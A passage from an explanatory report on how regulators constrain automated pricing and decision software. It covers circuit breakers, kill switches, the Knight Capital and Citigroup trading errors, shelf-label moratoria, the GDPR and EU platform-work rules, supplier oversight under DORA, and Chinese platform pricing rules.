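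The One Fair Price Act would replace this notice with its ban. Firms whose software changes prices more than once a day would instead have to disclose how often prices may change and what conditions affect them. This is easy for a firm that uses a fixed formula, but a firm that uses a learning algorithm may not know the conditions itself, so it might publish a list too vague to be useful.

### Circuit breakers

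Financial regulators have the most developed rules for stopping software once it has begun to act. A circuit breaker halts or limits trading after a large price move, whoever caused it. US share markets use two kinds:

| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| The index falls 20% | All share trading stops for the day |
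| One large company's share moves 5% from its average price over the last five minutes | No trades may take place outside that band, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
| A smaller company's share moves 10% | The same |

After the 2010 crash, regulators introduced price bands for individual shares, which are wider for very low-priced shares and towards the end of the day. The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. EU law requires every exchange to be able to halt or limit trading after a sharp price move, but lets each exchange set the thresholds.

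A badly chosen threshold can make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when a leading index had fallen 5%, and for the rest of the day when it had fallen 7%. Because the thresholds were so close, traders had good reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before a second one could stop them. The circuit breaker closed the market on 4 and 7 January, and regulators suspended the mechanism the day after the second closure.

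### Order limits and kill switches

Other safeguards apply to each firm's own software. Under a US rule adopted in 2010, a broker must block orders that exceed credit limits it has set in advance or that appear to be mistakes. More detailed EU rules, in force since 2018, require a firm that trades by algorithm to limit the price, value and number of its orders. The firm must receive alerts within five seconds of a problem and have a kill switch, the traders' term for a function that cancels all its unexecuted orders at once. Regulators can ask for a description of a firm's trading strategies and limits.

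A kill switch is useful only if staff know when to use it. In August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, installed new code on seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent millions of unwanted orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

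Automatic limits can also be set too loosely. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, only a few of which were visible without scrolling. Britain's financial regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the rest through to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A limit that rejected the whole order would have worked better than the warnings.

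### Could shops have circuit breakers?

Exchanges can stop trading for five minutes with little harm, but a supermarket can't stop selling food whenever a price jumps. A supermarket's circuit breaker would instead freeze the price at its last normal level or cap how far software may move it in a week. Such a cap would have stopped the two Amazon booksellers, but circuit breakers only protect against unstable prices, so they would do nothing about two shops that keep strawberries too high, at 7 dollars, for years.

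New Jersey's law includes a restriction on the equipment itself, a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). New York's Senate passed a bill that would have restricted the labels in grocery shops and pharmacies, but it stalled in the Assembly, according to *New York grocery pricing bill faces renewed push after stalling in Assembly* (2026). A moratorium is easy to enforce because inspectors can see the labels. But it blocks ordinary uses, such as marking down fruit about to spoil, and the evidence described earlier showed virtually no surge pricing at a chain that had the labels.

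### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. Few personalised prices are likely to have such significant effects. Official guidance gives the example of a price so high that it effectively shuts someone out of a product. An extra dollar on strawberries would not meet that standard.

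Platform workers have stronger rights under a 2024 EU directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. Only a human may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask the platform to explain and review decisions that software made or supported, and it must answer within two weeks. The platform must also tell workers how automated systems affect their work and pay, and evaluate those systems at least every two years.

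The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act cover only part of this field. They apply to a list of high-risk uses, which includes pricing life and health insurance, assigning work according to a person's behaviour or traits, and safety components in electricity supply. The list does not include ordinary retail prices, rents, stock ordering or freight planning. It would cover a delivery company's program for choosing drivers by their past behaviour, but not its program for setting customers' fares. High-risk systems must have a stop button or a similar way to halt them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on this list.

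### Reviewers who merely approve

A firm can formally comply with a rule requiring human review by paying someone to click "approve". Engin and colleagues dispute the assumption that a formal human presence is enough for accountability, and European courts have also begun to treat it as insufficient. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber closed the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud, so the GDPR's protections applied. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the same year that a company that calculates credit scores can itself be making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

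To prevent empty reviews, the platform work directive requires that reviewers have the training and authority to override the software, and it forbids platforms from punishing them for doing so. But it does not specify how long a review should take, and a reviewer with 30 seconds per case will probably approve most cases. Inspectors could test for this by adding known mistakes to the queue. If a reviewer approves 45 out of 50, the review offers little protection, regardless of the reviewer's formal authority.

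### Suppliers that finance depends on

An override is of limited use to a firm that cannot work without its supplier. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical function. European authorities also name the suppliers on which the financial system most depends and supervise them directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include BlackRock, whose Aladdin platform many investors share.

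The supervisors can inspect these suppliers and demand information. A supplier that refuses can face a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. The supervisors can only make recommendations on safety, but as a last resort national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the supplier. That threat is weak if too many banks depend on the supplier, so the exit plans matter more. Grocers have no equivalent duty, although the attack on Blue Yonder showed that many of them shared a supplier.

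### China's rules for platforms

Chinese rules in force since March 2022 regulate several parts of the loop. Companies may not use algorithms to charge consumers unreasonably different prices based on their preferences or buying habits. Users must be able to switch off recommendations based on their personal traits. Companies that assign work by algorithm must protect workers' pay, hours and rest. Companies must also register influential algorithms with the internet regulator, whose first public list included programs that assign food-delivery orders.

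Newer rules on platform pricing took effect in April 2026. They prohibit charging people different prices for the same product, without their knowledge, based on their willingness or ability to pay. They also bar platforms from forcing merchants to use systems that automatically match or cut prices. This protects merchants' ability to override automated pricing, which the American laws on personal data do not attempt to do. What platforms may do depends heavily on how officials interpret words such as "unreasonable".

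### When no single firm is in control

Most of these rules work only if a particular firm can be held responsible. An inspector can fine the shop that used a shopper's data or the platform that closed a driver's account. If high prices come from ten separate programs that react to one another, each firm can truthfully say that it made no agreement and broke no rule.

Rules that apply to the whole market can still constrain such a layer. A circuit breaker halts trading no matter whose program started a fall. Similarly, Austria has since 2011 limited when petrol stations may raise their prices, while letting them cut prices at any time. This slows upward price adjustments at every station, whatever software it uses. Such a rule also means that no firm has to slow its pricing before its competitors do.

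Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has a more general power. If it investigates a market and finds that a feature of it harms competition, it can impose remedies without showing that any firm broke the law. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. Either authority could in principle require sellers to change their prices less often, or forbid a common supplier from advising competing sellers. A full British investigation can take 18 months or more, which is fast enough to address rents or petrol prices but far too slow to address a crash. The authority would also have to show that the programs were keeping prices high, which would require the firms' code and pricing records.
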